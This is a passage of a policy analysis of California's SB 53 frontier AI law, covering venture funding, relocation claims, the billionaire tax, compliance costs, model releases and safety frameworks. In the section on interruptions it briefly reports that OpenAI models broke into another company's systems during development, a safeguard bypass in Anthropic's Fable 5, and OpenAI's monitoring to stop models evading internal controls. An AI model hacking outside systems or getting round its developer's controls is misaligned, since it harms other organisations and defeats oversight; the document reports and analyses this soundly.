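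Funding fell mostly because no company raised another round on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's earlier ones. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese analysis using Crunchbase data, counted a record 27 rounds of at least $1 billion worldwide in the third quarter. CB Insights found global funding down 14.8% from the previous quarter but up 52.9% from a year earlier. California received most of the giant rounds in the first half of the year, so their absence would reduce its total especially sharply with or without SB 53. The Seattle area had its best quarter in at least a decade, but its $3.5 billion was far too small to account for the change in the national total.

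AI stocks then fell, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). The available evidence does not show a matching fall in private funding, but that evidence is weak. The news site AlleyWatch counts only some US rounds. *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (AlleyWatch, 2026) found 333 deals worth $18.1 billion that month, whereas PitchBook recorded about 1,200 deals a month in the second quarter. AlleyWatch found $27.9 billion in September, of which four companies raised $9.9 billion.

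AlleyWatch's weekly lists are narrower still. *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted $4.3 billion in the week to October 24 and $2.7 billion the week after. The total was $5.8 billion in the week of the sell-off and $4 billion in the following one, then dropped to $1.1 billion in the week to November 21. The list for the week to December 5 gives $9.5 billion, but its summary names the same three leading companies as the one from two weeks earlier, so the figure may contain an error.

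One large round can dominate any of these weeks, and none of the lists separates California from other states. Investors and founders negotiate for weeks or months before announcing a deal, so rounds announced in November mostly reflect prices agreed before the sell-off. If falling stock prices reduce private funding, the effect is more likely to appear in early 2027. That would make it harder to judge SB 53's effect from funding totals, because California has the most AI companies and would lose the most from a national AI downturn.

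### Did founders start fewer companies?

Funding totals do not measure company formation well, because a founder may work for a year before raising money or may never raise any. The broadest measure is the Census Bureau's count of business applications, which covers requests for the tax numbers that employers need. The bureau publishes the count by state, but without a category for AI companies, which are a small part of all new businesses in California. A change in the state total could just as easily come from restaurants or construction firms.

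First-time financings, the first venture rounds that companies raise, are a closer measure of company formation. PitchBook and NVCA estimated 5,674 of them in the US in the first half of 2026, which put the year on course for a record of more than 10,000. The second-quarter report attributes much of the growth to AI. Coding tools have made software cheaper to build, and founders can use another company's model instead of training their own.

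These counts are somewhat uncertain because they include PitchBook's estimates of deals it has not yet recorded. PitchBook put the total number of US deals in the first half of 2026 at 9,646, but its figures for AI companies imply that it had recorded only about 7,500, so more than a fifth of the total was an estimate. J.P. Morgan, a sponsor of the reports, had described first-time financings in the first quarter as "steady but relatively subdued", which fits poorly with a record year.

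The published count is also national. If California's share of first-time financings matched its share of all deals, about 1,800 of the 5,674 companies would be Californian, but a law that discouraged founders there would make that assumption wrong. Deal counts by metropolitan area offer some indirect evidence:

| Area | Deals, first quarter of 2026 | Deals, second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
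| Bay Area | 669 | 761 | +14% |
| Los Angeles | 189 | 228 | +21% |
| New York | 490 | 523 | +7% |
| Boston | 181 | 202 | +12% |
| Austin | 102 | 100 | -2% |
| Miami | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The two Californian areas grew faster than the others in the table. But both quarters come after SB 53 took effect, so this comparison cannot show whether the law had already reduced activity by January. The figures also include later funding rounds by established companies.

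However, California's share of US deals may have fallen in 2026. PitchBook and NVCA wrote that the share of deals in the four main hubs, the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston, had "retreated from recent highs" in the second quarter. The Bay Area and Los Angeles together had 27% of US deals that quarter, below the 31.5% that all of California had in 2025. Including San Diego, Sacramento and the rest of the state would close some of that gap, but it is unclear how much. The first-quarter report doesn't help settle this, because its regional counts add up to 5,207 deals while its national estimate is 4,594.

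If California's share of new AI companies fell in 2026, the fall could be a continuation of an earlier trend. MUFG observed that US AI startups were spreading to more places, although funding stayed concentrated in San Francisco. It used PitchBook data up to October 31, 2025, only a month after SB 53 was signed and two months before its duties began.

### Seed funding

Seed rounds pay for a company's earliest work, so a fall in them would be an early warning. US companies raised $22.3 billion in 5,049 pre-seed and seed deals in 2025, according to NVCA. In the first half of 2026, typical deal sizes rose at every stage except seed. The clearest decline was in cybersecurity, where the number of seed deals fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) describes the wider US venture market as strong at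 the time. The decline was in one industry, and no evidence links it to California.

CB Insights found that the number of venture deals worldwide, across all stages, fell 18.1% in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. The number of AI deals fell 21.4%, although AI funding nearly tripled. In the US, however, PitchBook estimates that deals are running about 18% ahead of the 2025 pace. If CB Insights is right, investors are making fewer, larger investments in many countries, and a small startup in San Francisco may struggle to raise money for the same reason as one in Berlin.

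New venture funds are also becoming scarcer, which matters because small funds often back companies early. In the first half of 2026, 53 first-time US funds finished raising money, on course for the lowest annual total since at least 2016. PitchBook and NVCA attributed this to a lack of payouts from earlier investments, which left the pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds with less cash to commit. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that New York overtook the Bay Area in fund closings by newer managers for the first time in 20 years. This is a change in where investors raise funds, and New York funds can still back California companies.

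### How the law could discourage founders it exempts

One way SB 53 could reduce AI funding is through investors' expectations. An investor who hopes a company will become the next OpenAI must also expect it to become a large frontier developer under the law, and may pay less for it today.

For most startups this effect should be tiny. Suppose a company raises its Series A, usually the first large round after seed, at a valuation of $62 million, the US median in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose also that its investors think it has a 1% chance of ever crossing both thresholds, and that compliance would then cost $20 million in total. The expected cost is $200,000, or 0.3% of the valuation. Ordinary market movements are far larger, and the median Series A valuation has nearly tripled since 2020, when it was $21 million. The expected cost would be higher for a startup that planned from the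 beginning to train frontier models, but few startups do.

Even those companies have had little trouble raising money. Safe Superintelligence, which Crunchbase counts among the Bay Area's AI startups, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A lab like this is much more likely than a typical startup to pass the computing threshold. Investors might have put in even more without SB 53, but the law clearly did not stop them from investing.

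SB 53 could also discourage founders by making them fear future laws. They might see a light disclosure law as the first step toward something like SB 1047, or worry about having to follow different rules in every state. NVCA raised the second concern in its policy notes for the second quarter of 2026, where it described federal preemption of state AI laws as central for startups facing a "growing regulatory patchwork". But its first-quarter notes on California focused on a proposed one-time tax of 5% on residents worth more than about $1 billion, and did not name SB 53. The online summary of NVCA's yearbook mentions the law but calls it "SB 54". NVCA would probably have written more about SB 53 if it considered the law a serious threat to startups.

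Large developers could also pass on their costs or caution to companies that build on their models, through higher prices, stricter limits on fine-tuning or new contract terms. The trade groups raised a version of this concern in their September 2025 warning about modified models. Evidence would have to come from prices and contracts, because funding data would show the effect only once it was large enough to deter investors.

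Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs had warned that SB 53 risked "squeezing out startups". In the second quarter of 2026, the firm made 31 early-stage investments, more than any other investor on PitchBook's list, and 32 at the pre-seed and seed stage. It also raised $14.2 billion for new funds in the first half of the year. These figures do not suggest that the firm expected young companies to be squeezed out of the market, but they are national, so it could have shifted some of its investments away from California.

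This evidence doesn't include founders who decided not to start a company, or who chose Seattle from the start and so were never counted in California. A small effect would also be very hard to detect. If SB 53 had prevented 2% of California's 4,846 deals in 2025, or about 97, the state's share of deals would have been 31.1% instead of 31.6%. That share moved by 2.6 points between 2023 and 2024, before the law existed.

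## Did AI companies or investors leave California?

No large frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters out of California since Newsom signed SB 53, or to have named the law as a reason for moving anything. One of them, xAI, became part of a company headquartered in Texas, but its own head office is still in Palo Alto. Several technology billionaires left California around the end of 2025. January 1, 2026, was both the day SB 53 took effect and the residency cutoff for a proposed tax on billionaires, and the tax explains their departures much better than SB 53 does.

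News reports use "leaving" for at least five different things:

- A company moves its headquarters, usually taking senior jobs with it.
- A company reincorporates, which changes the state whose corporate law governs it. Nobody has to change desks.
- A company opens offices in other states and keeps its Californian ones.
- A company builds data centers in other states.
- A founder or investor changes residence, which affects that person's taxes but may not affect the company.

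Most predictions of flight were about the first of these. Reincorporation is the easiest to misread. In July 2025, for example, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would move the incorporation of its main business from Delaware to Nevada because it objected to Delaware's courts. The change had nothing to do with where its staff worked.

### The six developers

The table covers the five companies that Brookings named as likely to fall under SB 53, plus xAI.

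| Developer | Headquarters | Known changes since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | None, and it promised the state it would stay |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | None |
| Google DeepMind | London (Google is in Mountain View, California) | None, though Google's two founders began moving away |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | None, and its CEO agreed to stay for eight years |
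| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | None, and it was never based in California |
| xAI | Palo Alto, California | Merged into SpaceX, which is based in Starbase, Texas |

OpenAI is the only developer whose executives reportedly discussed leaving California. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that they had talked about relocating because of political resistance to the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta let the restructuring go ahead and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. OpenAI's continued presence is weak evidence about the effect of SB 53 because the company had promised to stay for a different reason.

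Meta disclosed in October 2026 that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed to stay in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances", according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). In return he receives non-voting shares that he can sell to cover a tax bill without losing control of the company. Meta made this arrangement because of the proposed tax on billionaires.

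There is much less evidence about office leases and hiring than about headquarters. A developer could keep its headquarters in San Francisco but do most of its hiring in Seattle, and the table would not show it. The clearest example of a recent office move is xAI's relocation to Palo Alto. Liu and Lindberg (2026), in *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*, described an October demonstration against the move. xAI was also spending more on staff. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its stock offering, reported that research and development pay at its AI business was $262 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase could reflect new hires or higher pay, and not all of it would have gone to people in California.

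### xAI becomes part of a Texas company

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, a month after SB 53's duties began. The unit then changed its name to SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded xAI, later announced another name, SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

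The merger put a Californian frontier developer under an owner based in Texas but did not move the developer out of the state, so it was not the departure that opponents predicted. CoStar's *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* describes Palo Alto as the corporate home of the merged company's AI business, with close access to Silicon Valley's engineers. SpaceX's own move to Texas came too early for SB 53 to have caused it, since Musk announced it in July 2024 and blamed a California law about gender identity in schools.

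The merger did not change xAI's position under SB 53 either. xAI's business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, more than six times the law's $500 million threshold. SpaceX as a whole had $18.7 billion. SpaceX's accounts treat the two companies as having been under common control before the merger, so SpaceX's revenue would probably have counted toward xAI's threshold even without it.

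The change of owner could still distort the funding statistics. A database that reclassifies xAI as a Texas company will lower California's share, and money that SpaceX raises in a public stock offering and spends on xAI's growth will not count as venture capital in any state.

### Data centers in Tennessee, Mississippi and Texas

Developers have put much of their computing equipment outside California. SpaceX trains its models in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. Vaughan reports in *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk's Texas Data Center Ambitions* that Musk later began planning data centers in Texas, where OpenAI and others are further along.

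Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, rents some of this capacity. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029 for computing at the Memphis, Tennessee, site, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. California's large share of venture funding therefore overstates how much of the money companies spend in the state. California would look much weaker in a measure of investment based on construction and equipment.

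SB 53 is unlikely to have caused xAI's choice of Memphis. CoStar attributes the choice partly to the availability of land and power, and xAI was already building there in 2024, before SB 53 became law. SB 53 also counts the computing used to train a model wherever the computers are, so a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is above the threshold whether it takes place in Memphis or Fresno.

### Did any company blame SB 53?

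SpaceX came closest to leaving California. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), it told investors in May that xAI faced regulatory risk from California's frontier AI law, the EU's AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Companies selling stock list anything that might hurt them, so this is a warning about costs and penalties and gives no reason for moving. It even suggests that moving would not remove the risk, since SpaceX had a Texas headquarters and still listed the California law as a risk to its AI business.

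A search of news coverage from September 2025 to November 2026, and of SpaceX's stock offering documents, found no statement by a frontier developer that it had moved a headquarters, office or data center because of SB 53. The search did not include a full reading of every developer's securities filings, or systematically cover earnings calls, local newspapers or executives' social media posts. A company may also keep its reasons for moving private, especially if the state's Attorney General can sue it.

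The lack of reports is still some evidence that no large developer left and blamed SB 53, because such news would have been hard to miss. The trade groups and investors who predicted departures would have had good reason to publicize one, and Musk has previously cited a law as his reason for moving a company. The evidence is much weaker for small startups, whose moves attract little attention.

### The proposed tax on billionaires

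The main alternative explanation for departures is Proposition 40, a ballot measure sponsored by a healthcare workers' union. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. The measure received its official title in December 2025, qualified for the ballot in June 2026 and went to voters on November 3.

Voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count Newsweek reported on November 10. The main opposition committee had raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). A competing measure, Proposition 42, would amend the state constitution to ban new taxes on financial assets. It led 51.7% to 48.3% in the same count, but the Associated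 Press had not called the result.

The cutoff date helps distinguish the tax's effect from SB 53's. A billionaire could avoid the tax only by leaving before January 1, 2026, so departures caused by the tax should cluster in the last weeks of 2025. Companies leaving because of SB 53 could have done so at any time in 2026.

The known departures are consistent with people leaving to avoid the tax. Brin and Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, started moving away before the cutoff, though Google itself did not move. News reports named six of the state's estimated 214 billionaires as having left around then, including the investor Peter Thiel and Travis Kalanick, a former chief executive of Uber. The evidence linking these moves to the tax is mostly their timing, though Brin's donation leaves little doubt about his opinion of it. SB 53 is an implausible motive for any of the six, because it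 places no duties on individuals who own shares in a developer.

These few people would have owed nearly $27 billion, more than a quarter of the $100 billion the union hoped to raise. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, estimated that almost 30% of the tax base had already left. It estimated that the measure would cost the state a net $38.9 billion, after counting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated that the tax could still raise about $100 billion. It found that the state's billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4% of the total.

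That dispute matters for NVCA's 2024 forecast that even slight migration would hurt California's revenue. If income tax receipts from the very rich fall over the next two years, departures before January 2026 will be part of the reason, and it would be a mistake to blame SB 53 for those departures.

David Sacks's move to Texas is harder to explain. Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, moved at the end of 2025, when Craft opened an office in Austin. The firm moved only partially, since it did not close its San Francisco office. The timing is consistent with Sacks leaving because of the tax, which he opposed. But he was also a prominent critic of state AI laws, so disapproval of SB 53 may have added to his reasons. Compliance could not have been one of them, because the act imposes no duties on a venture fund that trains no models.

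Among founders, Emil Barr, who runs the startup Flashpass in Columbus, Ohio, gives the account closest to the opponents' story. *California wants to tax billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Barr signed a lease in San Francisco in about October 2025, then canceled the move after looking at the state's regulations and taxes. He said he was "100% sure" that he wouldn't build a business in California. One reason he gave was the billionaire tax. He isn't rich enough to owe it, but he feared that a tax on millionaires would follow.

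SB 53 could discourage founders it exempts if they have the same fear that a stricter law will follow. Barr's complaint about regulation was broad enough to include SB 53, but he did not single it out. Flashpass makes software that helps government agencies connect people with work, which is very different from training frontier models. The company still has employees and investors in California, and Barr had never decided to move its headquarters there. One canceled lease is not enough evidence to judge how common this reaction is.

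Others with more at stake stayed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a tax bill of roughly $8 billion and said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. Sataua reports that Huang said his company works in Silicon Valley because of its talent pool.

### The Fortune 500 count

In 2026, Texas overtook California, 57 to 56, as the state with the most companies in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US companies by revenue (Altus, 2026, *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms*). The headline links the change to the billionaire tax, and critics of SB 53 could just as easily cite the change against that law.

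The ranking is very weak evidence of whether AI companies or investors left California. It counts all industries, so an oil company in Houston counts as much as Google's parent company. A one-company lead can result from a merger, or from one company's revenue falling just below the cutoff, without any company moving. The 2026 ranking also uses revenue from financial years that ended before SB 53 had been in force for long, if at all. It also covers frontier AI developers poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies when it came out, and Microsoft counts toward Washington's total. Among the six developers above, only Google's parent and Meta could have added to California's 56, and both were still in the state.

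### Would moving free a developer from SB 53?

Leaving California would almost certainly not exempt a developer from SB 53 if it kept doing business there. The law's definitions are based on computing and revenue, with no test for headquarters, place of incorporation or amount of business in the state. Reincorporating elsewhere, which Representative Lofgren had warned about in 2024, would therefore not affect whether the law applies. Microsoft has never had its headquarters in California, and Brookings still counted it among the companies that the law covers.

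SB 53 is worded more broadly than some other California laws. The state's rules on disclosing training data, for example, cover AI systems that developers make "publicly available to Californians". SB 53 has no such phrase, and its requirement to publish a transparency report applies regardless of where a new model's users are.

Courts might interpret SB 53 as having a territorial limit, although the Legislature did not write one. They generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside its borders, and Andreessen Horowitz had argued that many state AI bills interfere with interstate commerce. But in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. That law regulates sales in California, whereas parts of SB 53 regulate how a company manages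 risk while it develops a model and uses it internally. It is unclear how far the state could enforce those parts against a developer with no offices, staff or customers in California, though none of the six developers is in that position.

SB 53's whistleblower rules are the part of the law most likely to depend on location. They are in California's Labor Code, which mainly protects people who work in the state. If a developer moved its safety team from Palo Alto to Austin, those employees might lose some of the protection. Moving only the headquarters would probably not affect their protection.

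So a developer would gain little by leaving, and the move would be expensive. If it relocated 1,000 employees at $50,000 each, for example, the move would cost $50 million, equal to fifty maximum penalties under SB 53. California would still require the company to produce a framework, transparency reports and incident reports. The company would also risk losing engineers who did not want to move.

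Developers cannot escape SB 53 by moving, which weakens the prediction that the law would drive them away. For the same reason, the lack of departures does not show that SB 53 is easy to follow, since even a very burdensome law would cause few companies to leave if leaving did not exempt them. A developer that found the law intolerable would have more reason to withhold its models from Californians than to move its head office to another state.

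## Did the law raise costs or slow the release of models?

SB 53 has probably raised large developers' costs slightly, but no one has published a measurement of the increase. No developer is known to have delayed a model or withheld one from Californians because of the law. The clearest interruptions of 2026 had other causes. A federal order took two Anthropic models offline in June, and OpenAI paused some of its training that summer after its models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

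### Compliance costs

The official estimates cover only the state's own spending. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. Planning for CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million. The figures were based on the July 2025 draft, under which the Attorney General would have received incident reports. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated them for the September text, although the Legislature had by then reassigned the reports to Cal OES. The Justice Department's costs may therefore be lower, and neither analysis includes an estimate for Cal OES.

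A search of the web and research papers found no estimate of what developers spend on complying with SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". One of its writers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required by a California privacy law and a federal rule, but did not ask about SB 53.

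Securities filings don't include a figure for the cost of SB 53 either. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors that regulation could bring "increased cost of operations". But the heading of that warning covers more than a dozen areas of law, including sanctions and advertising, so the warning isn't specific to SB 53.

Hiring for compliance is hard to measure because it overlaps with work that developers already did. For example, a researcher who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons produces results for a system card that the company might have published without the law. The work that SB 53 adds is mostly writing regular summaries for Cal OES, running an anonymous reporting channel, and legally reviewing a framework that the company now has to follow.

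As an invented example, suppose complying with SB 53 takes 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $10 million would be about 0.03% of its annual revenue. The same team would cost 2% of revenue for a developer that had just passed the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

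The maximum penalty is also small relative to the largest developers' revenue. A single violation can cost at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. That amount was 0.03% of xAI's 2025 revenue. If the Attorney General proved a hundred separate violations by Anthropic, the penalties could total $100 million, or 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

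Delaying a release can easily cost a company more than the maximum penalty of $1 million. If a two-week delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by 1% during those weeks, it would lose about $13 million. A company that thinks only about fines would have little reason to hold back a profitable model. Companies would probably worry more about bad publicity or a state lawsuit shortly before a stock market listing.

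### Did releases slow down?

There is no official count of frontier model releases, but OpenAI and Anthropic released at least six new models in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex by early February, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June, GPT-5.6 Sol by August, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by November. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the last two in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

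That list leaves out releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and there is no matching total for 2025. It shows that major releases continued under SB 53, but not whether they became more or less frequent. Any full count would also depend on judgment calls. For example, Fable 5 belongs to the same class of model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, so the two could count as one release or two.

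SB 53 could delay a release if the transparency report took longer to prepare than the rest of the launch. If engineers finish on Monday and the report isn't ready until Friday, the law delays the release by four days, unless the developer would have waited for its system card anyway. Developers don't disclose how long they hold finished models while completing documents, so outsiders would not notice a delay of a few days.

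A company's own framework could cause longer delays, because SB 53 makes it unlawful to skip any tests the company has promised to complete before deployment.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disagreed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The dispute did not delay the model because OpenAI had already released it. It remains unclear whether every covered model released in 2026 came with a complete transparency report.

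### Interruptions with other causes

| What happened in 2026 | Reason | Connection to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners | Apparently the model's hacking ability | None known |
| Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers | Federal export-control order | None |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | None stated |
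| OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | The same, and a need for more evidence that the model would behave as intended | None stated |

The federal order came three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes it as a ban on access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. The company believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. SB 53 does not give California a comparable power to take a model offline.

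OpenAI interrupted some of its research under its own security standards, though the interruption could easily be mistaken for an effect of SB 53. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The post never mentions SB 53. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some research programs from running code or reaching the internet, then reviewed them one by one. On August 7, it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and applied its strictest controls to that model.

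OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models during training and testing, though SB 53 does not require this kind of monitoring. It estimated that the change adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing those models use. If it were a tenth, the overall increase would be 2%. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

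Anthropic argued in the same month that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause, citing a 186-page risk report. SB 53 applies equally to both companies, so it is a poor explanation for why only one paused.

The law may still have played a small indirect role. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If that policy also serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, ignoring it would have been unlawful. But a break-in at another company and the prospect of a worse one were much stronger reasons to stop than a $1 million penalty.

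### How OpenAI came to ask for a stricter law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it took a less direct approach, asking Newsom to accept federal or European safety commitments in place of state requirements. Around the same time, news broke that it had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to Democrats, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

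Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, which fits SB 1047 rather than SB 53. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents of SB 53 in September 2025, all business groups. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked against state requirements of this kind without formally opposing SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company began to support SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and then backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

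On August 21, 2026, three days after describing its training pause, OpenAI asked in a LinkedIn post for two changes to SB 53:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to prevent models from getting around internal controls.

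Under the first change, a model's access to its own developer's payroll system would not count as an incident if the model never reached another organization. OpenAI went a little further in September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems or confidential information their models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed without permission. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on August 3.

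OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that there might not be time to act on it. Lehane listed four other California bills that had passed and that OpenAI now supported, but he did not list an amendment to SB 53. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Legislature did not adopt the changes in 2026. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, and attributed its change of position to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

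### A safety measure, or a barrier to rivals?

The request makes sense on safety grounds, because OpenAI had just learned that a model can do damage before its release, and SB 53's reporting rules had not covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still unfamiliar with the idea that an unreleased model can be dangerous.

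Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could also create a "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, all of which slow development. Kimura thought the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when Lehane asked California to exempt small developers from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear".

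The size of the barrier would depend on who had to comply with the changes. If they applied to every frontier developer, not just the large ones, they could affect well-funded labs with much less revenue than OpenAI, such as Safe Superintelligence. In September, Lehane argued that safety requirements should cover only a handful of well-resourced labs.

The burden on small labs also depends on the type of cost. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing it covers costs a small lab less than a large one, because the small lab does less computing. A compliance team of a fixed size is a heavier burden for the small lab. Kimura's concern is therefore more convincing for staff and committees than for monitoring.

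The rivals most affected might be other large labs. OpenAI had already started paying for this kind of monitoring, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs but could add a lot to those of a competitor that had not. That would help OpenAI commercially, but it would also put careful companies at less of a disadvantage and, if the monitoring works, make the industry safer. A Google DeepMind employee made a related point to Business Insider, asking whether xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

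OpenAI's support is weak evidence that complying with SB 53 costs little. A company that found the law very burdensome would be unlikely to ask California to expand it. But OpenAI had other reasons to make the request, including the bad publicity from the break-in, a planned stock market listing and the hope that compatible state laws would become a national standard. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can also easily absorb costs that would matter to a newer lab.

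### The other developers and the trade groups

Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed the bill, and in December 2025 it praised the law for leaving companies flexibility and sparing smaller ones. By the summer of 2026, before OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53, Anthropic was pushing states for tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. However, Anthropic would give only the federal government, not states, the power to block unsafe models.

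Google's and Meta's views since the law took effect are unclear. Meta praised the law when it was signed, before the company had to comply. The DeepMind employee's comment about xAI was a personal opinion, not Google's position.

xAI has shown that it will fight a state AI law in court. In April 2026 a judge barred Colorado from enforcing alleged violations of its AI law until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. That law concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. There is no known lawsuit by xAI against SB 53, which suggests that the company finds it more tolerable or thinks a challenge would be harder to win.

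The trade groups' clearest statements about SB 53 are still their objections from September 2025. Their members vary widely in size, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for stricter rules does not mean the groups have changed their minds. Outside the industry, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes too quickly for more detailed rules to keep up.

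## How did developers publish the required frameworks?

All the developers most likely to fall under SB 53 already had a published safety policy when the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Only Anthropic and xAI are known to have published a document for the law before that date. Anthropic wrote a new one and kept its voluntary policy alongside it, while xAI revised and renamed its existing policy. OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026. Google and Meta each kept a single policy and revised it in the spring.

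These choices matter because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, but not with its other safety promises. The state will find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary policy.

### Policies that predate SB 53

AI companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

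The companies promised in Seoul to set tiered risk thresholds, to say which safeguards each would trigger, and to follow their own policies. The promises were not legally binding. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that the fuller version came six months after xAI's own deadline. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

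A policy written to meet the Seoul commitments could already address much of what SB 53 requires. METR found that all twelve policies covered safeguards for released models, eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Eight also described conditions under which the company would halt development, which SB 53 does not require. The most likely gaps were incident response and risks from internal use, because neither is among the nine common elements METR identified.

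This supports Anthropic's prediction that SB 53 would mostly formalize what developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, similarly found that modest bills that matched industry practice became law while stricter ones failed.
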